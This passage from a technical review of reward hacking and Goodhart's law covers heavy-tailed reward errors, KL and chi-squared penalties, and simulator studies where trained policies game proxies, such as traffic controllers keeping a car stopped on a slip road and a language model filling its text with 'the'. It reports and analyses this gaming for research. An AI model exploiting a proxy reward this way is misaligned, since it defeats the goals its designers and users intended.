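The firm needs to know *m*, τ² and σ², and a wrong guess brings back some of the curse. If it believes that true values have a standard deviation of 2 when it is really 1, it will expect 2.8 from a winner worth 1.8. A hierarchical analysis estimates *m* and τ² from the scores themselves, but it still needs a separate estimate of σ². For instance, the variance of the 100 scores is about 2, and subtracting an error variance of 1 leaves about 1 for the true values. *The optimizer's curse* (2026) describes a paper from a year after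 Smith and Winkler's that independently identified the same problem and also used this kind of analysis. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) discusses the simpler alternative of getting a second, independent estimate of the winner. Selection has not biased this estimate because the firm did not use it to choose.

### The same contest with heavy-tailed errors

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding *x* shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Formally, for every positive *t*, e^(tx) times that probability grows without limit as *x* increases. Suppose the error exceeds *x* with probability 1/x² for any *x* of at least 1. It exceeds 10 one time in a hundred and 100 one time in ten thousand. A standard normal error exceeds 10 less than once in 10²³ draws.

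An option can score 10 through different combinations of value and error. If both are standard normal, an even split of 5 and 5 is about 70 billion times more likely than a value of 0 and an error of 10, because two fairly unusual events together are far more common than one extremely rare one. With the heavy-tailed error, a value of 0 and an error of 10 is instead about 34,000 times more likely than the even split.

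| Error | Options | Winner's typical score | Winner's average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| Normal | 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 |
| Heavy-tailed | 100 | 12 | 0.3 |
| Heavy-tailed | 10,000 | 120 | 0.03 |

With normal errors, searching through more options keeps raising the true value of the highest-scoring one, though by less than its score rises. With heavy-tailed errors, going from 100 options to 10,000 loses most of the small gain. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, simulated this with up to 65,536 options and several distributions, giving most of the errors half the standard deviation of the true values. With normal errors, the winner's true value kept rising. In five of six cases with moderately heavy-tailed errors, it rose at first, then began to decline at around 100 to 1,000 options. With an extremely heavy-tailed error, selection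 never noticeably raised it.

### A large reward for a hundredth of a nat

Kwa and colleagues' main theorem concerns the KL penalty. If scores under the base policy are heavy-tailed, then for any target score and any KL budget, however small, some other policy stays within the budget and has an average score above the target. The theorem applies to language models, where the score depends only on the finished text, and it requires no assumption about how error and value are related.

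The heavy-tailed error from the last example shows how this works. Under the base policy, errors above 10,000 have a probability of one in a hundred million, and when they occur they average 20,000. Suppose a new policy raises their probability to 0.001 and leaves everything else in proportion. The expected reward goes up by about 0.001 × 20,000 = 20. The KL divergence is

0.001 × ln(0.001/0.00000001) + 0.999 × ln 0.999 ≈ 0.0115 − 0.0010 ≈ 0.01 nats

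The true value does not change, because it is independent of the error. With a standard normal error, the same divergence could raise the average error by at most 0.14.

More extreme outcomes can raise the expected reward by the same amount with even less KL divergence. Giving errors above a million a probability of 0.00001 also adds about 20 to the expected reward, but the divergence is only 0.00015 nats. This happens because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of how much likelier an outcome becomes, and heavy-tailed rewards grow faster than that.

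If true value is light-tailed (not heavy-tailed), a second theorem limits its average gain for a given KL divergence, and that limit approaches zero as the divergence does. There are therefore policies with enormous proxy reward, almost no KL divergence and no more true value than the base policy. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. "Catastrophic" means that optimisation achieves nothing, though true value need not fall below its starting level.

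The third theorem is more encouraging. Suppose that value and error are independent and light-tailed, that value has no upper limit, and that the scores follow a continuous distribution. Then the average true value of the best policy grows without limit as the penalty weight λ goes to zero. The best policy's reweighting factor, exp(score/λ), here equals exp(V/λ) × exp(X/λ). Because of independence, the error factor has no effect on the distribution of values, so the policy favours valuable outputs exactly as much as if it had been trained on the true objective at the same λ. With standard normal values and errors and λ = 0.5, the average score rises by 4 and the average value by 2, at a cost of 4 nats. (Strictly, the tails must shrink faster than any exponential. With an exponential tail, the penalised objective has no maximum once λ is small enough.)

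Kwa and colleagues prove two similar results for selection above a threshold, where an optimiser accepts any outcome that scores at least *t*. Both assume that error and true value are independent. If the error is heavy-tailed in a slightly stricter sense and the value's tail is sufficiently lighter, the average true value of accepted outcomes returns to the base level as *t* rises. If the error's tail instead shrinks faster than any exponential and value has no upper limit, the average true value grows without limit.

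### What training would find

The main theorem shows that bad policies exist, but not whether training would reach them. If a policy learns only from sampled answers, an error above 10,000 would occur about once in a hundred million tries. Kwa and colleagues also point out that low-divergence policies are only one kind of policy that scores highly. They think that with a fixed penalty weight, reward and divergence would more likely both grow, which might let true value grow as well.

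They are more pessimistic about the common practice of holding the KL divergence at a set level during training. Within that limit, a policy can give better answers, hack more often or hack more severely. Once the expected reward from hacking is large, the policy can increase its score by giving up some quality to make the hacks more severe. They argue this informally and offer no proof.

To see whether it could happen in practice, they trained Pythia 1B, a small language model, using a reward model to represent the true objective. The proxy reward was this objective plus a heavy-tailed error that depended on how often the word "the" appeared. Training adjusted the penalty to target a divergence of 0.5 nats. Midway through, the model wrote reasonable text that overused "the". Later, its answers were mostly that word, and the proxy reward passed a billion. A policy can evidently reach an extreme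 error by small steps if each step raises the score. However, the experimenters chose an error with this property, and they note that capping the reward would have prevented the result.

### Are real reward models heavy-tailed?

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one built on Pythia 1.4B. The Pythia model's scores on 30,000 sequences of random tokens were close to a normal distribution. Starling's scores were also close to normal on 16,000 short texts written by a Llama chat model, which is a more realistic base policy. Its scores on random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail.

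These results suggest light tails but can't establish them. Sixteen thousand samples contain almost no information about events rarer than one in 16,000, and the event in the worked example was several thousand times rarer still. The tests also measured the score, whereas the theorem about true value depends on the error. A light-tailed score usually implies a light-tailed error, because large errors would otherwise have to be cancelled by large true values of the opposite sign.

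To look further into the tail, Kwa and colleagues used a search method that repeatedly changes tokens to raise Starling's score. Its best sequence scored 2.24, not far above ordinary text, and the chat model would almost never have written it. A policy that produced this sequence 1 percent of the time would be about 13.35 nats from the base policy, for a reward gain of about 0.02. Keeping only the top-scoring answer in every 630,000 or so would produce the same divergence and a far larger gain. The paper prints the gain as 0.02571, but the formula beside it gives 0.019. The printed figure would be right if the base model's average score were −0.3329 rather than 0.3329, so the average probably has the wrong sign either in the formula or in the calculation of the printed gain.

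A stronger search might still find a heavy tail. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, trained a small model to attack a newer reward model with token sequences that did not have to make sense. Under a KL penalty, the resulting rewards had a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution. The set-up was artificial, since the reward model saw the response without the prompt. The measurements also describe the policy trained for the attack, whereas the theorems concern the tail under the base policy.

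El-Mhamdi and Hoang suspect that heavy tails will be common where a system changes the environment in which it is evaluated. They simulated a recommender whose users come to like whatever it shows them, and a designer who underestimates this effect. Among 100,000 candidate algorithms, the designer's measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the users' true satisfaction. The algorithm that scored highest on the measure gave a satisfaction of 986, while the best available gave 56,539. The discrepancy between the measure and true satisfaction was heavy-tailed, but this may be due as much to the satisfaction formula, which rises steeply near a perfect match, as to the feedback loop.

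### When the error depends on the value

Overoptimisation should not occur if reward models have light-tailed errors that are independent of value, but Gao and colleagues observed it. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors depend on value, so that the features that make a reward model overrate an answer may also make the answer worse.

Kwa and colleagues show that even a little dependence between value and error can make high scores mostly reflect error. In their example, value is standard normal. When value lies between −1 and 1, the error is normal with a standard deviation of 2, and otherwise there is no error. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of value. But a score of 10 with no error requires a value of 10, which is far rarer than a value between −1 and 1 with an error of 9 or more. Almost all high scorers therefore have values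 between −1 and 1. Kwa and colleagues give the limit of their average value as 0, but it is actually 1, because options with values near 1 need the least error to reach a high score. With either limit, further selection eventually stops helping.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang's paper deals mostly with independent errors, and Majka and El-Mhamdi's with dependent ones. The papers also define the forms of Goodhart's law differently, but both analyse the options whose proxy score exceeds a rising threshold.

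| Form | 2024 definition | 2025 definition |
|---|---|---|
| None | Not defined | Proxy and goal stay positively correlated, and the goal reaches its maximum |
| Benign | Not defined | The correlation fades to zero, but the goal reaches its maximum |
| Weak | The correlation fades to about zero | The goal stays below its maximum |
| Strong | The correlation turns negative | The goal falls to its minimum |

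El-Mhamdi and Hoang's strong law holds when the error has a power-law tail thicker than the goal's. The correlation turns negative because a power-law error known to exceed a large threshold *t* averages a fixed multiple of *t*, which is 2*t* for the error used above. An option worth 0 needs an error of at least 10 to score 10 or more, and those that do score 20 on average. An option worth 1 needs an error of only 9, and those that reach 10 average 1 + 18 = 19. The worse option therefore tends to have the higher score. (El-Mhamdi and Hoang use slightly thinner tails than this, so that correlations exist.) If the goal has the thicker power-law tail, the correlation among top scorers rises towards 1, and the proxy becomes an excellent guide.

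They also work out how far selection can safely go when the goal is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error is small and follows a power law. The smallest top share that can safely be kept is roughly √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation before selection. A correlation of 0.99 allows keeping the top 14 percent, while keeping only the top 1 percent requires 0.99995. This rule is not general. In their example where the goal also follows a power law, a strong effect appeared only at about the top one in four million.

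Even with a negative correlation, the goal in the evenly spread case falls only to 0.5, its average without selection. Whenever the error is independent of the goal, selection cannot push the goal's average below that unselected level, because a more valuable option always needs a smaller error to pass a threshold. The evenly spread case is therefore weak, not strong, by the 2025 definition. The average can fall below its starting point only if the error depends on the goal, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an example in which it falls without limit. In their example, the error has the same mean and variance at every level of the goal, but its tail is thickest where the goal is worst, so the highest scores come from ever worse outcomes.

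Majka and El-Mhamdi find that dependence matters much less when goal and error are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the error. The law stays benign. For a high threshold *m*, the average goal among selected options is approximately

m × (a + c)/(a + b + 2c)

where *a* is the variance of the goal, *b* that of the error and *c* their covariance. If *a* is 4 and *b* is 1, the goal averages 0.8m with independent errors, 0.71m with a covariance of 1 and the full *m* with a covariance of −1. The quantity a + c is also the covariance between goal and proxy, so in the normal case selection helps whenever the proxy was positively correlated with the goal to begin with. Ordinary data would reveal that. The guarantee comes from the normal distribution, in which the relationship seen in the middle continues unchanged into the tails.

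Their heavy-tailed example is strong in the 2025 sense. The goal averages 1 before selection and cannot fall below 0, and large errors occur mainly when it is close to 0. If the error exceeds *t* with probability 1/t², options that score above 100 have an average goal of about 0.0001. With the lighter tail 1/t³, it is about 0.000001. Majka and El-Mhamdi conclude that a lighter tail can make things worse, but they compare the tails at the same score threshold, and a score above 100 is a hundred times rarer with the lighter tail. When the same share of options is selected, the difference disappears, and the top one in 10,000 has an average goal of about 0.0001 with either tail.

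### Bounding the reward

Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded or light-tailed reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart. In the worked example, if a designer caps each outcome's reward at 10, moving a probability of 0.001 to the most extreme errors adds less than 0.01 to the expected reward, compared with 20 without the cap. The cap has to apply to each outcome because, if training maximises a bounded function of the *average* reward, a few huge rewards can still bring that function close to its limit with almost no increase in KL divergence, leaving no reason to improve the other answers.

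Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, tested a smooth bound on the reward. They subtracted the score of a reference answer, written by the starting model, from the score of the new answer. The Bradley-Terry formula converts this difference into the predicted probability that a person prefers the new answer, and they used that probability, which cannot exceed 1, as the reward. A lead of 3 gives a reward of 0.95 and a lead of 6 gives 0.998, so the policy gains little from extreme scores.

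They trained Gemma2-2B, a small open-weight model, with several versions of the reward. Another language model then compared each trained version's answers with the starting model's, adjusting for length. The win rate was 0.1 percent with the raw reward, 70.8 percent with the smoothly bounded reward, and 67.0 percent with rewards rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Clipping rewards to within one standard deviation of their running average gave 0 percent, probably because the average could keep rising during training, which would raise the ceiling too.

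This is good evidence for bounding rewards, but weaker evidence that heavy tails were the problem. Fu and colleagues attribute much of the benefit to a steadier critic (the network that predicts future reward during training), and the benefit was smaller with an algorithm that has no critic. Bounding rewards did little to raise the peak win rate. It mainly kept the win rate high for longer, which makes early stopping easier.

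Bounds also do not correct a proxy that ranks outcomes wrongly. In Gans's three-output example, the proxy was bounded, but strong optimisation still settled on the worst output. Bounds do harm when the true objective is itself heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, whose profits depend heavily on rare large gains and losses. Capping its reward would remove its incentive to take those rare events into account.

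Instead of imposing a hard cap, a designer could compress the scores by taking their logarithm. If an error exceeds *t* with probability 1/t², its logarithm has an exponential tail, which is light. This helps in KL-penalised training, where the size of the reward matters. It doesn't help with best-of-n or selection above a threshold, because the scores stay in the same order, so the same options are selected.

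### Penalties stricter than KL

Another option is to leave the reward alone and charge more for making rare outputs common. The chi-squared divergence averages the ratio π(y)/π₀(y) itself, where KL averages its logarithm:

χ²(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) · [π(y)/π₀(y)] − 1

In the worked example, the new policy makes the extreme outcomes 100,000 times more likely. The KL divergence is only 0.01 nats, but the chi-squared divergence is about 100.

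*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) gives a reason to prefer chi-squared divergence. Developers can check a reward model's errors only on answers like those in its training data. If the mean squared error on the base policy's answers is *e*, the average error under a new policy can be as large as √(e × (1 + χ²)). With *e* at 0.01, a chi-squared divergence of 1 limits the average error to 0.14, while a divergence of 100 allows about 1. A chi-squared penalty therefore directly limits how much the errors can distort training, however they relate to the true value. Huang and colleagues prove that their method does nearly as well as any policy whose answers the data cover well, assuming that the true reward is bounded and that people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula.

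Zhang and colleagues study a wider family called Rényi divergences, which have an adjustable order. Order 1 is KL, order 2 is ln(1 + χ²), and higher orders penalise large ratios even more. They prove that for any order above 1, capping the divergence limits how far the expected reward can rise, even with some heavy-tailed rewards. Their theorem covers tails such as e^(−√t), which are heavier than exponential but lighter than any power law, so it does not apply to the 1/t² error in the worked example.

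Zhang and colleagues made a reward model's scores heavy-tailed by raising them to the sixth, eighth or tenth power while keeping their signs. Under a KL penalty, the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed. Under Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, it rose and levelled off. But every run used a penalty weight of 1, and a Rényi divergence of these orders is never smaller than the KL divergence between the same two policies. The Rényi penalties were therefore also heavier, and a larger KL weight might have prevented some of the collapse.

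The theorem also limits only the proxy reward. Zhang and colleagues apply it to best-of-*n* and conclude that it avoids severe catastrophic Goodhart for the tails they cover, because the reward grows slowly with *n*. But a modest rise in the proxy can consist almost entirely of error, as happened in Kwa and colleagues' best-of-*n* simulations where the winner's true value fell.

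## Traffic, epidemic and insulin controllers trained on correlated proxies

Unlike a language model that answers a single prompt, a traffic or insulin controller acts thousands of times, and each action changes the situation in which it acts next. Small changes in its actions can therefore add up to large changes in the situations it reaches, which a penalty on the actions alone may not capture.

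Researchers have studied the problem in simulators, where they can calculate the true reward even though training uses only the proxy. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) simulated road traffic, a COVID-19 epidemic in a city modelled on Austin, Texas, a patient with type 1 diabetes, and the video game Riverraid. Pan and colleagues wrote nine flawed proxies, trained neural networks on each, and measured the true reward. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) reused three of the simulators to test a definition of reward hacking and a remedy for it.

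### Average speed as a stand-in for commute time

In one of the traffic simulations, cars join a highway from a slip road. Most cars follow a standard model of human driving, and a neural network sets the acceleration of the others. The true objective is mainly to keep the average commute short. The proxy replaces commute time with the average speed of all the cars, which seems reasonable because people usually get home sooner when traffic moves faster.

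Pan and colleagues found that small networks merged their cars onto the highway, which slightly slowed the cars already there. Larger networks kept their cars stopped on the slip road. The average speed rose because the highway cars far outnumbered those on the slip road and could drive faster with nobody merging. But the average commute became much longer because the people on the slip road never reached their destinations.

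Suppose 20 cars are on the highway, one is on the slip road, and each has 5.4 km to go. If the single car merges, it averages 20 metres per second and the others 27, for an average speed of 26.7 and an average journey of 203 seconds. If it stops, the others can drive at 30 and the average speed rises to 28.6. But once the stopped car has waited about 11 minutes, the average journey is longer than if it had merged. Further waiting keeps adding to the average journey time, but the car's speed can't fall below zero. Average speed was a good guide to commute time only while every car eventually joined the highway, as human drivers do because they want to get somewhere.

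### Larger networks and abrupt changes

Pan and colleagues sort their proxies into three types. A misweighted proxy measures the right things but weights them wrongly, for instance by penalising lane changes too lightly. With an ontological error, the proxy uses a different quantity to represent the same idea, such as speed instead of commute time. With an error of scope, the proxy covers too small an area or period, for instance by measuring speeds only near the junction.

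Pan and colleagues varied the size of the networks by factors of 100 to 10,000. With five of the nine proxies, larger networks tended to earn more proxy reward and less true reward. In four of those five, the true reward dropped suddenly at some size as the network switched to a different kind of behaviour. They call this a phase transition. Three of the four cases were in traffic, and the other was an epidemic proxy that left out the political cost of restrictions. Larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, but the public had to accept strict rules while few people were visibly ill. Whether this is a failure depends on how much political cost should count.

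The fifth failure was gradual. The proxy was a diabetic patient's health risk, and the true objective was the cost of treatment to a patient with little money. Larger networks reduced the risk but used more insulin. At $0.32 per unit of insulin and $1,350 per emergency visit, the extra insulin cost more than it saved. Laidlaw and colleagues later made health risk the true objective and cost the proxy, which is probably closer to what most patients want.

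Greater capability did no harm with the other four proxies. One of them rewarded a Riverraid plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and so scored more points, which were the true objective. (Some agents did find a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level.)

Besides larger networks, three other increases in capability also tended to lower the true reward, in one experiment each: longer training, finer control of a car's acceleration and more testing for infection. Gao and colleagues had found no such effect of size in language models, but they compared only two sizes, which can easily miss an abrupt change.

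If behaviour changes abruptly as networks grow, it is hard to predict from smaller ones. Pan and colleagues therefore tried to detect bad policies by comparing each policy's actions with those of a smaller network that people had already checked. They scored each detector by how often it rated a bad policy as more suspicious than a good one, so guessing would score 50 percent. Each detector scored 88 or 89 percent on its best task but below 60 percent on at least one of the five.

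### Why an unhackable proxy is so rare

These examples look like reward hacking, but it is hard to write a definition that covers them and little else. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) starts with the safest case, an unhackable proxy. A proxy is unhackable if switching from one policy to another never lowers the true reward when it raises the proxy.

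They illustrate this with a cleaning robot in a house with three equally important rooms. If the proxy counts only the attic, cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning both other rooms, so the proxy is hackable. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable as long as the robot's policy is a fixed list of rooms.

The two-room proxy is hackable, however, if the robot can also act at random. Cleaning the attic on a random half of days then earns more on the proxy than cleaning the kitchen every day (0.5 a day against 0), but its true reward is lower (0.5 against 1).

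The general proof uses the occupancy measure, the distribution of situations and actions that a policy meets over time:

μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) × Σ γᵗ × (probability of being in situation *s* and taking action *a* at step *t*)

The sum runs over all steps. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight, and the factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to one. A policy's average reward is the sum of μ(s, a) × R(s, a) over all pairs, so it is a linear function of the occupancy measure, like the height of a tilted plane. If the planes for two rewards tilt in different directions, some small move goes up on one and down on the other. When policies can act at random, small changes to them can move the occupancy measure in every possible direction. To rule out changes that raise the proxy but lower the true reward, the proxy must therefore rank all policies exactly as the true reward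 does, unless one of the two is constant.

Skalse and colleagues show that it makes no difference to consider only policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy. But if the list of policies is finite, there is always an unhackable proxy that ranks them differently from the true reward. They conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable, and that developers should validate any policy trained on one before using it.

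They also admit their condition is arguably too strict. Under it, a dish-washing reward counts as hackable because a robot could, in principle, neglect the dishes and solve climate change, though nobody expects training to produce this. Nearly every proxy fails the condition, so it also can't help a designer choose between proxies.

### Correlation under a base policy

Laidlaw and colleagues used a base policy to define reward hacking. It let them exclude absurd proxies, such as the true reward with its sign reversed, which nobody would expect to give good results when optimised. It also let them set the level of true reward below which a result counts as hacking.

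*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts a definition of reward hacking that it describes as less strict than the one from Skalse and colleagues. The definition covers any proxy that has a positive correlation, *r*, with the true reward across the situations the base policy encounters and the actions it takes. Reward hacking occurs if a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. The proxy is hackable if an optimal policy for it earns less true reward than the base policy.

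| Setting | True reward | Proxy | Base policy | Result of optimising the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Short average commute | Average speed | Imitates a model of human driving | The car stops on the slip road |
| Epidemic | Health, economic and political costs | Omits political cost | Imitates hand-written and real government strategies | Strict rules before illness is visible |
| Insulin | Low health risk | Low insulin cost | Imitates a standard insulin controller | Glucose leaves the healthy range |
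| Tomato garden | Plants watered | Also rewards standing in a sprinkler that makes all plants look watered | Trained on the true reward, then made to act randomly 10 percent of the time | The robot stands in the sprinkler |
| Language model | Score from a large reward model | Score from a much smaller one | Trained on example answers | Text drifts towards nonsense |

In all five settings, Laidlaw and colleagues found that the proxy and the true reward were positively correlated under the base policy, and that optimising the proxy lowered the true reward below the base policy's level. The correlation depends on which policy's behaviour is measured. Pan and colleagues had found a negative correlation between the average-speed proxy and the true reward, but they measured it on their own networks, early in training and at their best proxy score, rather than on human-like driving.

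Because the base policy is the threshold, not all overoptimisation counts as hacking. In Gans's three-output example, average quality peaks at 0.86 and then declines, but the decline counts as hacking only when quality drops below the starting value of 0.743. What counts as hacking also depends on the choice of base policy, and a poor one makes hacking rare by definition.

### Why limited drift protects the true reward

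The new definition leads to a guarantee. Rescale both rewards so that under the base policy each averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Call the rescaled proxy *P* and the rescaled true reward *T*. Then

P = r·T + e

where *e* is the part of the proxy that the true reward does not explain. Under the base policy, *e* averages zero and has variance 1 − r². Under a new policy, the gain in the proxy is *r* times the gain in the true reward, plus the new average of *e*. The proxy misleads only to the extent that this average rises above zero.

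The chi-squared divergence limits how far it can rise. Applied to the occupancy measures of a new policy, μ, and the base policy, μ₀, it can be written as

χ² = Σ [μ(s, a) − μ₀(s, a)]² / μ₀(s, a)

By a standard result, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, moving from the base policy to the new one can change the average of any quantity by at most its standard deviation under the base policy times √χ². The average of *e* is therefore at most √(1 − r²) × √χ², and rearranging gives

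true gain ≥ [proxy gain − √((1 − r²)·χ²)] / r

Laidlaw and colleagues propose training on the expression in square brackets, which amounts to maximising the proxy minus a penalty proportional to √χ². The base policy scores zero, so the best policy scores at least zero and can't have a lower true reward than the base policy. A better proxy needs a smaller penalty, because √(1 − r²) shrinks as *r* grows.

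This guarantees only that the true reward won't get worse. If the bracket is above zero, the true reward must improve, and designers who know *r* can calculate the bracket without seeing the true reward. But for every value of *r* between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct cases in which some policy improves both rewards and no policy makes the bracket positive. In these cases, much of the proxy's variation comes from starting conditions that the policy can't influence. The result also requires both rewards to have finite variance, which excludes the most heavy-tailed errors, and the new policy can only enter situations and take actions that also occur under the base policy.

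A penalty on actions offers no such protection, and Laidlaw and colleagues prove this for KL, chi-squared and other divergences of the same family. In their construction, a policy may start in a good situation and has a small chance at each step of moving permanently to a bad one. Suppose the chance is 1 percent under the base policy and 2 percent under the new one. The KL divergence between the two policies' actions is only 0.004 nats per step. Yet with a discount factor of 0.99, the new policy spends only a third of its discounted time in the good situation when it starts there, compared with half for the base policy. Something similar happened in the insulin simulator, where a policy that gave only slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step let glucose move far outside the healthy range.

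Penalties on actions and on occupancy are identical for a language model that writes a single answer, but they differ for an agent that uses tools, because its environment responds to its actions.

Laidlaw and colleagues also prefer chi-squared to KL because it charges far more for making rare behaviour common.

### Results with each kind of penalty

Nobody can calculate the occupancy measure directly in a large simulator, so Laidlaw and colleagues trained a second network, a discriminator, to tell which of the two policies had produced a given situation and action. Its output estimates how many times more common that pair is under the new policy, and the training process subtracts a penalty based on this estimate from the reward. They call the method Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO).

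The table gives the median true reward over five runs, using the best penalty weight for each method. Traffic and insulin figures are in thousands.

| Training | Traffic | Epidemic | Insulin | Tomato garden | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 | 16.37 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 | 9.16 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 | 16.81 |
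| Chi-squared on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 | 16.94 |
| KL on occupancy | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | 6.86 | Same as on actions |
| Chi-squared on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 | Same as on actions |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 | Not tested |

The insulin results are the strongest evidence for penalising occupancy. Action penalties did no better than the base policy, while occupancy penalties achieved over 80 percent of the improvement from training on the true reward. In traffic, by contrast, an ordinary KL penalty on actions already produced most of the improvement.

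Whether the penalty used KL or chi-squared divergence mattered less than whether it applied to actions or occupancy, except in the tomato garden. Laidlaw and colleagues also tried penalties based on situations alone. These gave the best epidemic result (−10.24) with KL, but barely improved on the base policy in traffic (−2.18) with chi-squared.

For the language model, chi-squared mainly improved reliability. When another language model compared the answers with the base policy's, the median win rate was 52.8 percent with chi-squared and 51.5 percent with KL. But the worst of the five KL runs won only 11.9 percent of the time, while the worst chi-squared run won 52.0 percent.

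These figures make every method look better than it would in practice, because Laidlaw and colleagues used the true reward to choose the penalty weight. A designer who could not see the true reward might easily choose a bad weight. In traffic, the best weight for the chi-squared penalty on occupancy was 0.00004. At half that weight, the median was still −1.35, but the results varied so much between runs that at least one must have failed badly. At a quarter of that weight, the median was −54.

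Increasing the penalty did not always make the policy safer either. With the heaviest weight tested on insulin, the median was −113.3, well below the base policy's −72.6. That weight was large enough for the guarantee to apply at any correlation, so the problem must be in the training or the estimate of drift.

### Training against the worst plausible reward

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) reports evidence that the estimate of drift was unreliable. In traffic, the original discriminator's error stayed at about 1.4 throughout training, the same as guessing. Two policies that behaved alike could also produce that error, but it fell below 0.2 with much longer training in the paper's own version. Training ORPO's discriminator more thoroughly also made ORPO's policies enter fewer situations that the base policy never met.

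Liu and colleagues' main proposal is to change the training objective. Many different true rewards have the same correlation with a given proxy, so they train the policy to do as well as possible under whichever of these rewards is worst for it. This max-min problem would normally require training an adversary alongside the policy, but here the worst reward has an explicit formula. Roughly, it is lowest in the situations that the new policy visits much more often than the base policy does, with an adjustment based on the proxy reward.

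The bound comes from splitting the rewards the other way round. Write T = r·P + e′, where *e′* is the part of the true reward that the proxy does not explain. It has variance 1 − r² and no correlation with the proxy under the base policy. Let *g* be the gain in the standardised proxy. Some drift is unavoidable in producing this gain, and it accounts for g² of the chi-squared divergence. That drift does no harm through *e′*, because *e′* and the proxy are uncorrelated. Only the rest of the divergence matters:

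true gain ≥ r·g − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − g²)

Suppose the proxy has gained 1 standard deviation and the correlation r is 0.8, so that √(1 − r²) is 0.6. With a divergence of 1.5, the true reward must rise by at least 0.8 − 0.6 × √0.5, or about 0.38 standard deviations. With a divergence of 5, the lower bound is 0.8 − 0.6 × √4 = −0.4, so the true reward could fall by 0.4 standard deviations despite the same gain in the proxy.

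The bound from Laidlaw and colleagues gives 0.33 and −0.43 for the same two cases. The newer bound is the best possible from this information, since some reward with the right correlation attains it. But both bounds reach zero at the same divergence, g²/(1 − r²), which is about 2.8 here. They therefore guarantee improvement for exactly the same policies and differ only in the size of the guaranteed gain, though that difference can affect the policy that training selects.

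In Gans's three-output example, the correlation between the proxy and the reward is 0.88. At λ = 0.01, the chi-squared divergence is 2.9 and the bound guarantees that quality rises by at least 0.04. At λ = 0.005, the divergence is 23 and the bound allows quality to fall by as much as 0.19. The actual changes match these limits because, with only three outputs, a reward with that correlation can differ from the proxy in just two ways, and the example uses the worse one.

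Liu and colleagues tested their method in the same five settings. It had the best worst-case return, and its true reward was competitive with ORPO's. The worst-case result is unsurprising because the method trains policies to do well on almost exactly that measure. They also excluded runs that entered situations the base policy never encountered, where the worst case is unlimited, and reported separately how often this happened.

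A second test depended less on the training objective. For traffic and the epidemic, Liu and colleagues drew 1,000 possible true reward functions at each of several correlations, each a weighted sum of known features such as commute time and acceleration. Their policies had higher average rewards than ORPO's, and those rewards varied less across a wide range of correlations.

They also offer a version that is trained on the assumption that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. This rules out bizarre worst cases and identifies the features on which the policy is most vulnerable, which could help designers repair the proxy. This version's advantage shrank when the true reward included features missing from training.

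### Where the correlation and the base policy come from

Both guarantees require a known correlation. If a designer assumes 0.8 but the real figure is 0.5, the bound for the policy with a divergence of 1.5 is −0.11 instead of 0.38. Liu and colleagues say there is no principled way to choose the value. They tried several and chose 0.3 for traffic, 0.7 for the epidemic and 0.9 for insulin because these gave the best worst-case returns, so the values are not measurements of the real correlation.

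The guarantee is also nearly useless when the correlation is low. The divergence is always at least g². At a correlation of 0.9, a policy's divergence can be up to 5.3 times that minimum and the policy is still guaranteed to be an improvement. At 0.3, the limit is only 1.1 times the minimum, so almost all of the policy's drift would have to go directly into raising the proxy.

People could estimate the correlation by rating a sample of the base policy's behaviour. Laidlaw and colleagues show that if a learned reward's mean squared error on such behaviour is at most 20 percent of the true reward's variance, the correlation is at least 0.8. However, a sample may contain none of the rare situations where the two rewards differ most. A thousand ordinary journeys might not include a car that waits an hour on the slip road, and the estimated correlation would then be too high.

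The guarantees also depend on the quality of the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues show that if the base policy is nearly optimal, a policy with a positive bound will be too, but staying close to a mediocre one can limit improvement. In the epidemic simulator, even the best penalised controller achieved only about a fifth of the improvement from training on the true reward. Its base policy imitated existing strategies, and any strategy that required doing something the base policy never did would have an infinite chi-squared divergence from it, however well the strategy worked.

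## Limiting how hard a proxy is optimised

The drift penalties for traffic and insulin controllers worked well only at the right weight, which researchers found by looking at the true reward. A designer who can't see the true reward could instead keep the proxy unchanged and decide in advance how much to optimise it.

### Quantilisers

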